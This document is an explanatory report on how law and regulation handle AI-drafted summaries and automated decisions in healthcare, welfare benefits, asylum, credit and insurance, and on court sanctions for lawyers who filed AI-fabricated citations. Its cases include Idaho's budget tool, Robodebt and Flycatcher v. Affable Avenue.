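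### AI-written notes and summaries

FDA's guidance gives an example of AI software that uses a radiologist's findings to propose a summary for the report, including a diagnostic recommendation based on guidelines. FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against this software, provided that a professional reviews, revises and finalises the text. This policy doesn't apply if the software analyses the scan itself.

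Many clinicians now use ambient scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note. In its 2025 guidance on these products, NHS England expects practitioners to review and correct the draft before anyone acts on it. NHS England also warns that products that use generative AI to summarise consultations are likely to qualify as medical devices in the UK.

A draft note needs a different kind of evidence link from an answer about a guideline, because its source is the conversation. If the note records that the patient has no allergies, the link should open the part of the transcript where someone asked her about them. The transcript can contain mistakes too, so an important statement may need a link to the audio. Some services delete the recording for privacy, and then nobody can check the note against what people said. In that case, the clinician should review the note while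 she still remembers the conversation, checking for omissions as well as errors.

### The clinician who signs

Professional bodies hold clinicians responsible for what they sign. The UK's medical regulator, the General Medical Council, requires doctors to keep clear and accurate records, and its standard makes no exception for machine-drafted text. In its 2024 guidance, the US Federation of State Medical Boards holds physicians responsible for how they use AI and expects them to be able to give a reason for following an AI recommendation. A guideline, together with the facts that show it applies to the patient, would be a good reason, but the system's recommendation alone would be a poor one.

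Neither body requires a doctor to open every link. A doctor who knows from training that a dose is standard can give a reason for it without rereading the source. She has less excuse for signing a statement about a patient's history that she never checked and couldn't have known otherwise.

In a negligence claim, the patient generally has to show that the clinician fell below the standard of a reasonably competent professional and that this caused the injury. Suppose the system wrongly answers that the pregnant patient doesn't need aspirin, even though the guideline it links to recommends aspirin for women with her history. The clinician doesn't open the link, and the patient develops pre-eclampsia. A court would probably ask whether a competent clinician would have relied on the answer without checking it.

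The link could count against the clinician, because it made the check so easy. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand proposed that someone is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. This closely resembles the comparison between the cost of a check and the loss it is expected to prevent. Courts in medical cases usually pay more attention to what competent professionals do than to such a calculation. But if most clinicians come to open the source before prescribing, a clinician who doesn't will find her decision harder to defend.

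Even then, the patient might lose her case, because aspirin lowers the risk of pre-eclampsia but doesn't eliminate it, and she may be unable to prove that taking it would have kept her well. If the guideline itself had been wrong, a clinician who opened the link would have read the same wrong advice, so the failure to check wouldn't have caused the harm.

Besides the clinician, a developer might be liable for a defective product, and a hospital for how it introduced the software. If a hospital buys a summary tool to save time, then schedules appointments so tightly that doctors have no time to open the sources, it would have trouble arguing that they were supposed to check every claim.

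## Eligibility: giving people the reasons and evidence for a decision

A clinician who doubts an AI-written note can ask her patient about it, but a benefits caseworker usually decides about someone who isn't in the room and who learns of the decision by letter. The claimant often knows the facts better than anyone at the agency, so she could correct a mistake quickly if the letter showed what the agency believed and why. The same is true of people who apply for credit, insurance cover or asylum.

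### Two refusal letters

Under the hypothetical scheme with a three-month deadline, suppose the claimant applied on 20 June. Her employer's letter gives 31 March as her last day at work, so she met the deadline with ten days to spare. The AI summary gives 3 March. The caseworker relies on the summary and refuses the claim. The agency could send either of these letters:

| Part | Letter with only a conclusion | Letter with the full basis |
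|---|---|---|
| Rule | "You do not meet the conditions for this benefit." | You must claim within three months of your last day at work (regulation 4, as in force on 20 June). |
| Fact | None | Your last day at work was 3 March. We received your claim on 20 June. |
| Document | None | Letter from the bakery, second paragraph. We enclose a copy. |
| Step | None | Three months from 3 March ended on 3 June, so you claimed 17 days late. We found no good reason for the delay. |

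If she gets the short letter, she can't tell whether the problem is her leaving date, her savings or her address, so she has to guess what to prove in an appeal. If she gets the full letter, she can point to the words "31 March" in the enclosed copy.

She would spot the error from the date alone, because she knows when she stopped work. She can see from the document who made the mistake. If the bakery's letter did give 3 March, she would need the bakery to correct it. An adviser can use the rule to look for exceptions, and the last sentence gives her a reason to mention that she was in hospital.

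Unlike the caseworker, she can also find omissions without reading the whole file. If the agency lists the documents it considered, she'll notice that the hospital letter she sent is missing.

Writing the full letter also helps the caseworker catch mistakes. To fill in the document line, the caseworker has to open the bakery's letter and will probably see the right date. This benefit is lost if an AI system writes the full letter from its own summary, because it can repeat the same misreading in all four lines.

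### Notice and a hearing

American law on such letters largely comes from the Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York had stopped people's welfare payments before giving them a hearing. The Court held that this violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Before payments stop, a recipient must receive timely notice that details the reasons, and a chance to confront witnesses against her and present her own arguments and evidence in person. The decision-maker should state the reason for the decision and indicate the evidence he relied on, but doesn't have to write a full opinion.

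The short letter would fail this test. The full letter goes further than the test requires, because it identifies a paragraph and encloses it.

Some decisions need less procedure than the Court required in *Goldberg*. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court told judges to weigh the person's interest, the risk of error and the likely value of extra safeguards, and the burden on the government. This is similar to deciding whether a check is worth doing, except that judges must count the claimant's loss.

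### The Idaho budget tool

*K.W. v. Armstrong* applied these principles to budgets that software had calculated. The plaintiffs were adults with developmental disabilities who qualified for care in an institution but lived at home or in the community. Idaho's health department gave each of them a yearly budget for support. An assessor visited, filled in a six-page inventory of the person's needs and entered the answers in a form. The software started with a fixed sum and adjusted it for each answer. For one plaintiff, it started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and then adjusted for the other answers.

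Such a calculation shows what changed the figure, much as a feature attribution does, but not why an assessor decided that someone needed less help than last year.

In 2011, the department cut budgets and sent notices that didn't explain the cuts. Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), a summary of the federal appeal, records the department's argument that calculating a lower budget didn't deprive anyone of property. The appeals court disagreed, and it also found the notices inadequate because people couldn't prepare a response without knowing why their budgets had fallen.

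The department's third draft of the notice let the assessor tick a box to confirm that she had "observed or verified" a change. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) considers an assessor who learns only from someone else that a participant now speaks and dresses better. She could tick the box without writing anything more, and the participant wouldn't know why his scores had changed. The judge rejected the draft because a notice has to explain what the assessor relied on. Both sides had agreed that the department didn't have to attach the evidence itself.

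Even a perfect notice would have reported a doubtful figure. To build the tool, the department began with 3,512 participants' records and discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Many of the rest had identity numbers that matched nothing in its systems, and one gave a budget of $24 million. The software finally used 733 records, about a fifth of the original number. (The decision puts the loss at 66%, apparently without counting the first 1,300.)

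The department argued that 733 records were enough for statistical purposes. The judge answered that so many known errors pointed to unknown ones and to poor quality control. The department's own staff estimated that the tool set inadequate budgets for up to 10% or 15% of participants, which would be several hundred people. They knew the tool needed recalculating every year but hadn't recalculated it, and they had never checked how many budgets were too low.

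Before the department abolished human reconsideration, reviewers raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered, so a second look often changed the result. That figure can't be applied to all budgets, since people with adequate budgets presumably had little reason to complain.

The replacement appeal process was weak. A manager could raise a budget only for the person's "health and safety", a phrase nobody had defined in writing, and people whose appeals she rejected weren't told why. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian or conservator to help them. The judge ruled that the tool's unreliability itself violated due process. He ordered the department to produce plans for testing the tool, defining "health and safety" and securing a suitable representative for every participant who appealed.

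Despite a court order, Idaho still hasn't introduced a fair replacement system, according to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, an account by the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represents the plaintiffs. In 2024, the court appointed a special master to speed up the work.

### Robodebt

Idaho built its tool on bad records. The Australian government's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, used real tax records to support claims that those records couldn't prove.

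The scheme took a person's total income over a period longer than a fortnight from the tax office and spread it evenly over every fortnight in that period. It then compared the result with the income the person had reported when claiming benefits. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Averaging her A$26,000 over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, including the 13 fortnights in which she correctly reported earning nothing. The system counts that A$13,000 as unreported income and calculates that she owes money.

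A link from this debt to her tax record would lead to a genuine document with the right total. That document is evidence that she earned A$26,000 this year, but not that she earned A$1,000 in this fortnight. Adding a citation to every debt letter would have made the scheme look better documented without making any of the debts valid.

The scheme also changed who had to prove what. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) explains that people whose figures didn't match owed a debt unless they supplied enough information to explain the difference. The agency therefore treated silence as proof of a debt, although someone may not reply because they have moved house or can't find payslips from four years ago. The UTS commentary *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* adds that the letters didn't explain the basis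 of the debts.

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million. The Canberra Times reported that, in a test case brought by Deanna Amato, the conclusion that she had a debt was "irrational, in the requisite legal sense". The government already had evidence of her fortnightly income in the amounts she had reported.

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia declared welfare debts invalid where the government had relied only on averaged tax data. The declaration would not cover a debt if the government also had evidence that the person probably earned a steady wage, such as a set of equal payslips. Automation repeated the error hundreds of thousands of times, but the legal defect was the lack of evidence that the person's income was steady.

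A tribunal rejected Robodebt's income averaging in many individual appeals, but the government kept using it for everyone else. In June 2026, the court approved A$475 million in compensation, after an earlier settlement of about A$112 million. The judge noted many documented cases of people whose deaths were connected to a debt from the scheme.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies give people a clear path to review, explain automated decisions in plain language, and open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. It also recommended publishing tribunal decisions that reach significant legal conclusions, which would help later claimants' advisers find them. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* describes a public consultation on turning the first of these recommendations into law. iTnews' *Gov considers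 automated decision-making laws* reports that the government has agreed to draft a right to request "meaningful information" about how automated decisions are made.

### Summaries of asylum interviews

In Britain, the Home Office has tested language models in asylum cases. The transcript of an asylum interview can exceed 50 pages, and a decision-maker may return to it weeks later. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports a pilot of a tool that summarises these transcripts. The pilot ran in two units for eight weeks in May and June 2024, with 60 decision-makers using the tool and 15 working without it. It ran for another eight weeks that autumn, with 45 using the tool and 15 working without it. Participants recorded how they handled 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it.

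Participants with summaries took 23 minutes (32%) less on average to review transcripts, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. Participants recorded their own times, and the Home Office chose the two units because they were available.

Technical specialists reviewed every summary before anyone used it and removed 9% for being inaccurate or incomplete. None of the summaries contained references to the transcript, because the designers left these out to keep the pilot simple. The 9% doesn't measure missing references, although reports of the pilot sometimes merge the two points.

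Quality checks found a similar share of sound decisions in both groups, but specialists had already removed the faulty summaries. Without their review, roughly one summary in eleven would have reached a decision-maker with errors or gaps. The 23-minute figure apparently excludes the specialists' time, and checking a summary against 50 pages could easily take longer than that.

A missing detail can matter a great deal in these cases. Suppose an applicant said in her interview that police came to her house in March and again in June, but the summary mentions only March. If her written statement mentions the June visit, a decision-maker who relies on the summary may think she has changed her story.

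The missing references also affected the officials, some of whom said they saved little time because they couldn't tell where in the transcript the information came from. In the survey, 77% felt the summary helped them to understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information, and 23% weren't fully confident in it. These figures seem to come from 26 responses, so 23% would be six people.

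None of the 11 decision-makers interviewed after the second phase felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence that the summaries had no influence, because people who over-rely on a system don't usually notice that they do.

The Home Office also tested a search tool for its policy notes on applicants' home countries. Users said they got enough information and references for 82% of their queries, and they saved 37 minutes per case. They had to open the full note before using it in a decision. This is a sensible rule for a general source, and the Home Office could apply it to transcripts by linking every statement in a summary to the question and answer it is based on.

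EIN, a British immigration law information service, reports a legal opinion arguing that the summarisation tool and the policy tool both create new text for the decision-maker instead of just indexing the sources. According to EIN, the opinion describes both tools as in use, but *Asylum*, an undated Home Office answer to Parliament, states that the department had not yet rolled out the summarisation tool. *Automating the hostile environment*, by the campaign group Open Rights Group, reports that the policy tool is available to all asylum decision-makers. A separate ministerial answer from April 2026, also titled *Asylum*, describes the summarisation tool as an aid that cannot decide a claim (Norris, 2026).

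Applicants do not learn when officials use these tools in their cases, according to *The use of AI in the UK asylum system*, a notice for an event at SOAS, a London university. An applicant who receives a refusal with the full reasons can still dispute a false statement about her interview. But she won't know to ask for the summary, which might show that the tool left out other things she said.

### Credit refusals

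American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to give the specific, principal reasons for refusing credit, or to tell applicants that they can request them. Saying that an applicant's score was too low is not enough. The reasons must also be the ones the lender acted on, so a lender can't substitute a plausible reason that is easier to explain.

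These reasons can be very short. The official commentary on Regulation B lets a lender write "length of residence" without explaining how that counted against the applicant. The applicant learns which factor mattered, but not what the lender believed about it. If the lender has recorded that she moved in last month, when she has lived there for nine years, the notice might not reveal the error.

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that relied on a credit report to refuse an application must name the agency that supplied it. The applicant can then get a free copy and dispute any mistakes. This lets the applicant see the report, but not which entry in it led to the refusal.

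In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) stated that lenders can't use a model so complex that they can't give specific and accurate reasons for their decisions. In a second circular in 2023, it added that lenders can't choose the closest reason from a sample form if the form doesn't contain the real one. The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so lenders need to check that a circular is still in effect before relying on it. Circulars interpret the law but don't create duties. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, so it remains even if a circular is withdrawn.

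### Insurance coverage

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that provide Medicare benefits, mainly to Americans aged 65 or over. Under a 2023 Medicare rule, a plan must base its decision about whether care is medically necessary on the individual patient's circumstances, including her medical history, her doctors' recommendations and their notes. In 2024, the Medicare agency explained that plans may use algorithms, but that a predicted length of stay alone can't justify ending a patient's care in a nursing facility.

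Suppose software uses data from thousands of similar patients to predict that an 84-year-old with a broken hip will need 14 days of care. On day ten, her wound becomes infected. The prediction may be excellent for the group, but it doesn't account for her infection. A letter citing the prediction and the full dataset behind it would still leave out the fact that decides her case.

Medicare's regulations come closer to the full refusal letter than most. If a patient makes a fast-track appeal against the end of her nursing care, the plan must send her a detailed explanation that describes the coverage rule and where to find it, with enough facts about her to show how the rule applies. The plan doesn't have to identify the chart entry behind each fact, or send the explanation to patients who don't appeal. The 2023 rule separately requires plans that write their own coverage criteria to publish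 them with a list of the supporting evidence.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies a similar principle to the state's health plans and insurers. An AI tool that reviews requests for treatment must consider the patient's own clinical history and can't rely solely on data about a group. Only a doctor or another qualified professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary, but a doctor can sign the tool's refusal without opening the patient's chart. California's existing requirement to explain the clinical reasons for a refusal helps patients more, because it gives them reasons they can challenge.

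In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a lawsuit filed in 2023, patients' families allege that UnitedHealth used a program called nH Predict to cut off nursing care that doctors considered necessary. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several claims but let the breach of contract claims continue, partly because UnitedHealth had promised in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make decisions. The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true.

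The complaint puts the program's error rate at about 90%, because patients who appealed won that often. Like Idaho's 62%, this figure covers only the decisions that people challenged. The complaint also alleges that about 0.2% of patients appeal. If so, 1,000 refusals would lead to two appeals, and we could infer very little from those two about the other 998. The low appeal rate is more worrying than the error rate, because a right to contest decisions can correct few mistakes if almost nobody uses it.

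### European rules

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. When such a decision is permitted on the basis of a contract or the person's consent, she can demand human involvement, give her side and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to meaningful information about the logic involved. If the organisation collected data about her from someone else, it must also give her any available information about the source. A claimant could therefore learn that the bakery where she used to work supplied her leaving date.

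In case C-203/22 (2025), an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that it could help to explain how far different data would have changed the result. In the benefits case, the agency could write that the claimant would have been in time if she had left work on or after 20 March, so she would know that the decision depended only on her leaving date.

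Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so if a caseworker reads an AI summary and makes the decision herself, the agency can argue that the article doesn't apply. The Court of Justice limited this argument in 2023, when it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. It is less clear whether the same reasoning covers a summary, which reports facts without recommending an outcome.

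The EU AI Act covers many systems that only assist a human. Its high-risk class includes many systems for deciding on public benefits, assessing creditworthiness and examining asylum claims. For health insurance, the class includes systems for risk assessment and pricing, but it doesn't clearly include those a private insurer uses to refuse payment for treatment. Systems that perform only a preparatory task can also fall outside the class unless they profile people. A developer might argue that summarising a transcript is preparatory, although the summary can determine which facts the official considers.

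The main articles divide the work as follows:

- Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically in logs.
- Article 13 requires developers to give the organisations that use a system enough information to interpret its output.
- Article 14 requires effective human oversight, including awareness of automation bias.
- Article 26 requires organisations that use a system to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and to tell people when they use it in decisions about them.
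- Article 86 gives a person seriously affected by a decision the right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

EU lawmakers have postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, credit and asylum, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

An Article 12 log need not contain evidence for a claim. It could show that the system processed the claimant's file at 10:32 on 24 June, using a particular software version, without showing where the date 3 March came from. Keeping the log for six months may also not be enough if she discovers the mistake late or an appeal takes a year.

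### Canada's directive

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that federal departments use to make decisions, including those that only support an official's decision. A department first assesses a system's potential impact on a scale from I to IV. From level II upwards, the department must give a meaningful explanation with every refusal of a benefit or service. At level I, a web page explaining common results can be enough.

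As amended in 2023, the directive lists what an explanation should contain: the system's role, the data and where they came from, the criteria applied to the person's data, the output, and the main factors behind the decision. A department that followed this list carefully would produce something close to the full refusal letter. But the department could also describe the source of the data as "employer records", which wouldn't help the claimant find the sentence with her leaving date.

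### Reasons, logs and sources

None of these rules requires a source for each claim:

| Rule | Reasons for the person | Logs or records | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Goldberg* and *K.W.* | Yes | No logs required | Indicate the evidence relied on, but no need to attach it |
| Regulation B | Yes, specific and principal | Lenders keep application records, generally for 25 months | None in the notice |
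| Medicare Advantage | Yes, in more detail on a fast-track appeal | No AI logs specified | Coverage rule and patient's facts, but not the chart entry |
| SB 1120 and existing California law | Yes, including clinical reasons | Tools open to inspection | Criteria used, but not a source for each fact |
| GDPR | Logic of automated decisions | No AI logs specified | Available information on the origin of data from others |
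| EU AI Act | Main elements of the decision | Yes | None for each claim |
| Canada's directive | Yes, at levels II to IV for each refusal | Departments document decisions | General description of data and their source |

An agency could comply with most of these rules and still send a letter with the wrong date. If it had to give specific reasons, the claimant would usually see the date and could recognise the mistake, whereas a duty to keep logs would mainly help an auditor who already suspects one. If an agency can make only one improvement, giving the claimant the fact and the document behind the decision is probably the better choice.

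### Evidence that an agency wants to withhold

Idaho's assessors scored participants with a commercial questionnaire booklet of about 20 pages, then copied the scores by hand onto worksheets. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The department let participants look at specific questions and answers but not copy them, and it refused to allow the booklet at appeal hearings. The publisher warned that copying would cause it substantial losses and would let people prepare their answers.

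The US District Court for the District of Idaho accepted that these concerns were real but found that the risk of error outweighed them, because nobody could prove a scoring mistake without the score sheets. It proposed disclosing only the pages a participant needed, under an order restricting their use. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach to trade secrets in C-203/22. A company that objects to disclosure must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

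Suppose a neighbour tells a benefits agency that a claimant was still working at a bakery in May. The agency could withhold the neighbour's name but give the claimant the allegation and the dates it covers, so that she can reply with a payslip or a rota. If she appeals, the tribunal can read the neighbour's original report and judge whether the agency described it fairly.

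## Legal work: certifying that authorities exist and say what is claimed

Each side in a lawsuit routinely receives the other's citations and has a strong reason to look for mistakes in them, whereas a benefits claimant may have to appeal before she sees the evidence behind a decision. Courts expected lawyers to check their own citations long before language models existed. Courts now disagree about whether AI calls for a new rule, and whether a lawyer should have to certify only that a cited case exists or also that it supports her claim.

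### The duty to read

In American federal courts, the duty comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer who files a document certifies that, to the best of her knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, her legal contentions have support in existing law or in a nonfrivolous argument for changing it. The rule doesn't mention citations, but in *Park v. Kim* (2024) the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states applied it to a lawyer who had cited a case that ChatGPT invented. The court held that lawyers must at least read the authorities they rely on, and so confirm that those authorities exist and are valid.

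By looking up and reading the decision, the lawyer in the tenancy case can check whether it exists, whether her quotation matches it and whether the court was discussing heating at all. She still needs a citator to find out whether a later court overruled it.

The American Bar Association, a voluntary professional body, advised lawyers on generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 (2024). Before filing AI output, a lawyer should review its citations and analysis and correct any errors, including a failure to mention controlling authority. The opinion offers no shortcut for checking citations in court filings, but it is more flexible about other work. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate may not need to read every contract in the set.

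England's High Court heard two cases together in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). In one, a barrister had cited five cases that didn't exist. In the other, 18 of 45 cited cases didn't exist, and the solicitor had relied on his client's research. The court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, even when someone else did the research. In *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority*, the barrister Matthew Lee describes the basic discipline as making sure that an authority exists and says what the lawyer claims.

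### *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*

The toy company Flycatcher sued Affable Avenue and other businesses for trademark infringement. In June 2025, Affable's lawyer, Steven Feldman, filed a brief, or written argument, asking the court to dismiss the lawsuit. Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, found that at least 13 of the cases it cited didn't exist and that eight real ones didn't contain the words Feldman had quoted. He emailed Feldman a list and asked him to tell the judge. Feldman asked MacMull to check his corrected draft, and then falsely claimed to have informed the court. Four days after his first email, MacMull wrote to the judge himself.

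Judge Katherine Polk Failla describes what happened next in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026). She ordered Feldman to explain why she shouldn't penalise him. His reply compared lawyers to the scribes of ancient Assyria. It also attributed a quotation to *Mata v. Avianca*, a well-known 2023 decision about invented citations, but the words came from an article about *Mata*. In August, he submitted another brief, which cited a non-existent case, *Himmelstein v. Comcast*. He had meant a New York decision with a similar name, which he and others had already cited correctly in the same lawsuit.

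Feldman testified that he found cases through Google and vLex, a research service with AI features, and then had AI review his first brief three times. He ran some of the arguments through vLex, checked the citations with a program called Paxton AI, and had AI check the brief once more. He admitted that he never fully checked the citations himself. He could have used Westlaw and Lexis, the main commercial databases, through a bar association library, but he said he didn't have time to go.

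Feldman suggested that the automated reviews had introduced the errors. Failla didn't believe him and concluded that AI had invented the cases from the start. Even if his account were true, she added, he would have violated Rule 11 by citing cases without reading them. AI reviewers can share mistakes, so even three reviews may miss them, and nothing in this process required anyone to open a case.

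Feldman also said that when he couldn't get a proper citation for a case, he looked for other decisions that cited it. Failla accepted that this is part of good research, but it shows only what another court thought the case said.

Fourteen of the brief's 60 cited cases didn't exist. On 5 February 2026, Failla struck out Affable's filings and entered default judgment against it, so Affable lost without a ruling on its defence. Damages will be decided later. She called this an extraordinary step and weighed five factors: Feldman's bad faith, the harm to others, the pattern of misconduct, his failure to correct it and the likelihood of more. She gave heavy weight to his repeating the misconduct after clear warnings. She found bad faith because he knew that his use of AI would probably produce faulty citations, or deliberately avoided finding out. She didn't object to lawyers using AI.

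The opinion describes no misconduct by Affable itself, but American law generally binds clients to what their lawyers do. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that Affable's remedy would be to sue Feldman for malpractice. To win, Affable would generally have to prove that a competent lawyer would have got it a better result.

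On 9 October 2026, Failla ordered Feldman to pay $38,877.59 for MacMull's fees and costs, according to The National Law Review (2026). MacMull had asked for $43,086.59. Failla accepted his rate of $575 an hour but cut the fees by 10%, largely because Feldman worked alone and had limited means. She rejected Feldman's argument that MacMull's work had been unnecessary, since courts depend on opposing lawyers to report faulty citations.

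These figures imply roughly 73 hours of work, including the time MacMull spent on the fee request. At a minute per case, checking whether his 60 cases existed would have taken Feldman an hour.

### Real cases, wrong claims

*Coomer v. Lindell*, a defamation case in Colorado, shows what a lawyer can get wrong even when the cited case is real. Before the trial, the defence filed a brief with nearly thirty defective citations. One of its lawyers eventually admitted using AI to draft the brief, and Judge Nina Wang imposed two $3,000 sanctions. After the trial and the sanctions, the defence filed another brief. It claimed that the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Colorado and nearby states, had recognised in *Capital Solutions* that a jury's punitive damages award is final.

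*Capital Solutions* exists, but a Kansas trial court decided it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Possible $5K Sanctions for Repeated Mis-Citation in Coomer v. Lindell* (2026) reproduces Wang's explanation that the case was about whether a jury should set the amount. It didn't concern whether a judge could later change that amount.

The lawyer replied that the error was minor because the legal principle was correct, and said he had used no AI except Westlaw for research. Wang doubted that human error explained everything, and imposed a $5,000 sanction, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *$5K Sanctions for Repeated Mis-Citation in Coomer v. Lindell* (2026).

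His defence amounts to saying that the claim was true but poorly linked to its source. A poor link matters more in court than in an encyclopedia because the source of a legal rule affects its force. A Tenth Circuit decision binds a judge in Colorado, while a Kansas trial court's decision can only persuade her. The wrong attribution therefore made the argument look stronger than it was, even if the principle was correct.

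Government lawyers make these errors too. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a dispute about military health cover, the plaintiff noticed that a federal prosecutor's office had filed a response with fabricated quotations and misrepresented holdings, and the judge checked and agreed with him.

AI can also introduce errors into a brief after a lawyer has researched it properly. The Daily Record's *As AI hallucinations hit court filings* (2026) describes a Maryland firm whose lawyers told a judge that they had researched their cases in Westlaw and then edited the briefs with a closed AI system, which introduced errors into the quotations. The firm stopped using the tool on documents with citations. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports a Louisiana case in which a law clerk caught fabricated quotations in a draft written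 with Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to fix them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were missing from the cited decisions or misrepresented them, and fined the lawyer $1,000. Lawyers should therefore do the final check after the last AI edit.

### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps the best-known record of these errors, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. The list held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 22 September, it had grown to 2,046, including 1,397 in the United States, according to The National Law Review's *The Fifth Circuit Warned Lawyers to Verify Citations* (2026).

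The total can only grow, but the number of new cases may be falling. *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (Legal Reader, 2026) counts 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, more than the 526 in all of 2025, and describes the problem as accelerating. But *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports that the number of new cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Both reports can be right if the peak came early in the year. Charlotin attributes the fall to greater awareness and better models, according to *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026). Part of the fall could also reflect a delay in his finding recent decisions.

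Fewer fabricated citations wouldn't necessarily mean less checking. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* notes that newer models cite more cases per document, including less familiar ones that can take longer to verify.

Legal Reader also reports an analysis of 3,609 errors by LawDistrict, a company that sells legal documents:

| Type of error | Share |
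|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | 53% |
| Misrepresented real case | 26% |
| False quotation | 20% |

These are shares of the errors that people caught, and a fake case is much easier to catch than a misrepresented one. Suppose judges and opponents notice 80% of fake cases but only 20% of misrepresented ones. Lawyers would then have filed about 66 fake cases for every 53 in the database, and 130 misrepresented ones for every 26. Misrepresentation would be about twice as common as fabrication, even though fabrication is about twice as common in the table. Nobody knows the true detection rates, so the table can't establish which error is more common.

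The database misses other cases as well. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that judges don't mention every error that someone spots, and that most American decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to find online. Charlotin also leaves out fake citations unrelated to AI, so his list can't show whether lawyers make more citation errors than they used to.

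The database also doesn't show how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, so it is hard to compare groups of lawyers. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, studied 114 American cases involving lawyers up to October 2025 and found that 90% of the firms had 25 lawyers or fewer. Small firms may be less careful, file more of the documents in these courts, or have fewer staff to catch mistakes before filing. Half of the 34 cases in which a tool was named involved ChatGPT, which could reflect how many people use it.

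### The rules, test by test

The Tenth Circuit's Rule 46.5 takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is the first rule from a federal appeals court that requires human verification of every citation, according to Baker Botts' *Every Cite, Every Time* (2026), a law firm's analysis. Anyone who signs a filing certifies that a human independently verified that:

- the cited authorities exist
- the quotations and citations are accurate
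- each authority supports the proposition it is cited for

The signature also certifies that the filing complies with other rules and ethical duties. If the filing doesn't comply, the court can treat the affected argument as abandoned, strike the filing, or dismiss the appeal. It can sanction the signer, the client or both.

In September 2026, the court proposed a rule that covered only documents prepared with generative AI. The final version applies whether or not AI was used, although Henderson still describes it as a rule for filings that use AI. The change avoids disputes about what counts as using AI, such as whether a grammar checker counts. A judge who finds a case like *Capital Solutions* in a brief also doesn't have to establish whether AI or a person made the mistake.

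Other rules cover fewer tests:

| Rule | The authority exists | Quotations are accurate | The authority supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 11, as applied in *Park v. Kim* | Yes, by reading it | Not mentioned separately | Yes, through the duty to make tenable arguments |
| Tenth Circuit Rule 46.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Texas proposal | Yes | Yes | Only that holdings are not fabricated |
| Florida amendment | Yes | Not mentioned separately | Unclear |
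| Ontario Rule 4.06.1, as adopted in 2024 | Yes | No | Not in the certificate |

The Supreme Court of Texas has given preliminary approval to amendments under which signing a filing would certify that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. The court hoped to bring them into force in October 2026 but had issued no final order when Baker Botts wrote on 1 December. The firm reads the amendments as not requiring lawyers to certify that the authorities they cite support their claims. Suppose the tenant's lawyer writes, "A tenant may withhold rent while the heating is broken", and cites a real decision about a broken lift. She would probably comply with the Texas proposal, because she hasn't invented a case, a quotation or a holding, but the Tenth Circuit's rule would require her to verify that the decision supports her sentence.

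Florida's amendment, as quoted by UNC Law Library, requires filers to verify that authorities "exist and are accurately cited". "Accurately cited" could mean that the volume and page are right, or that the decision says what the lawyer claims. The second reading is the safer one for a lawyer to assume.

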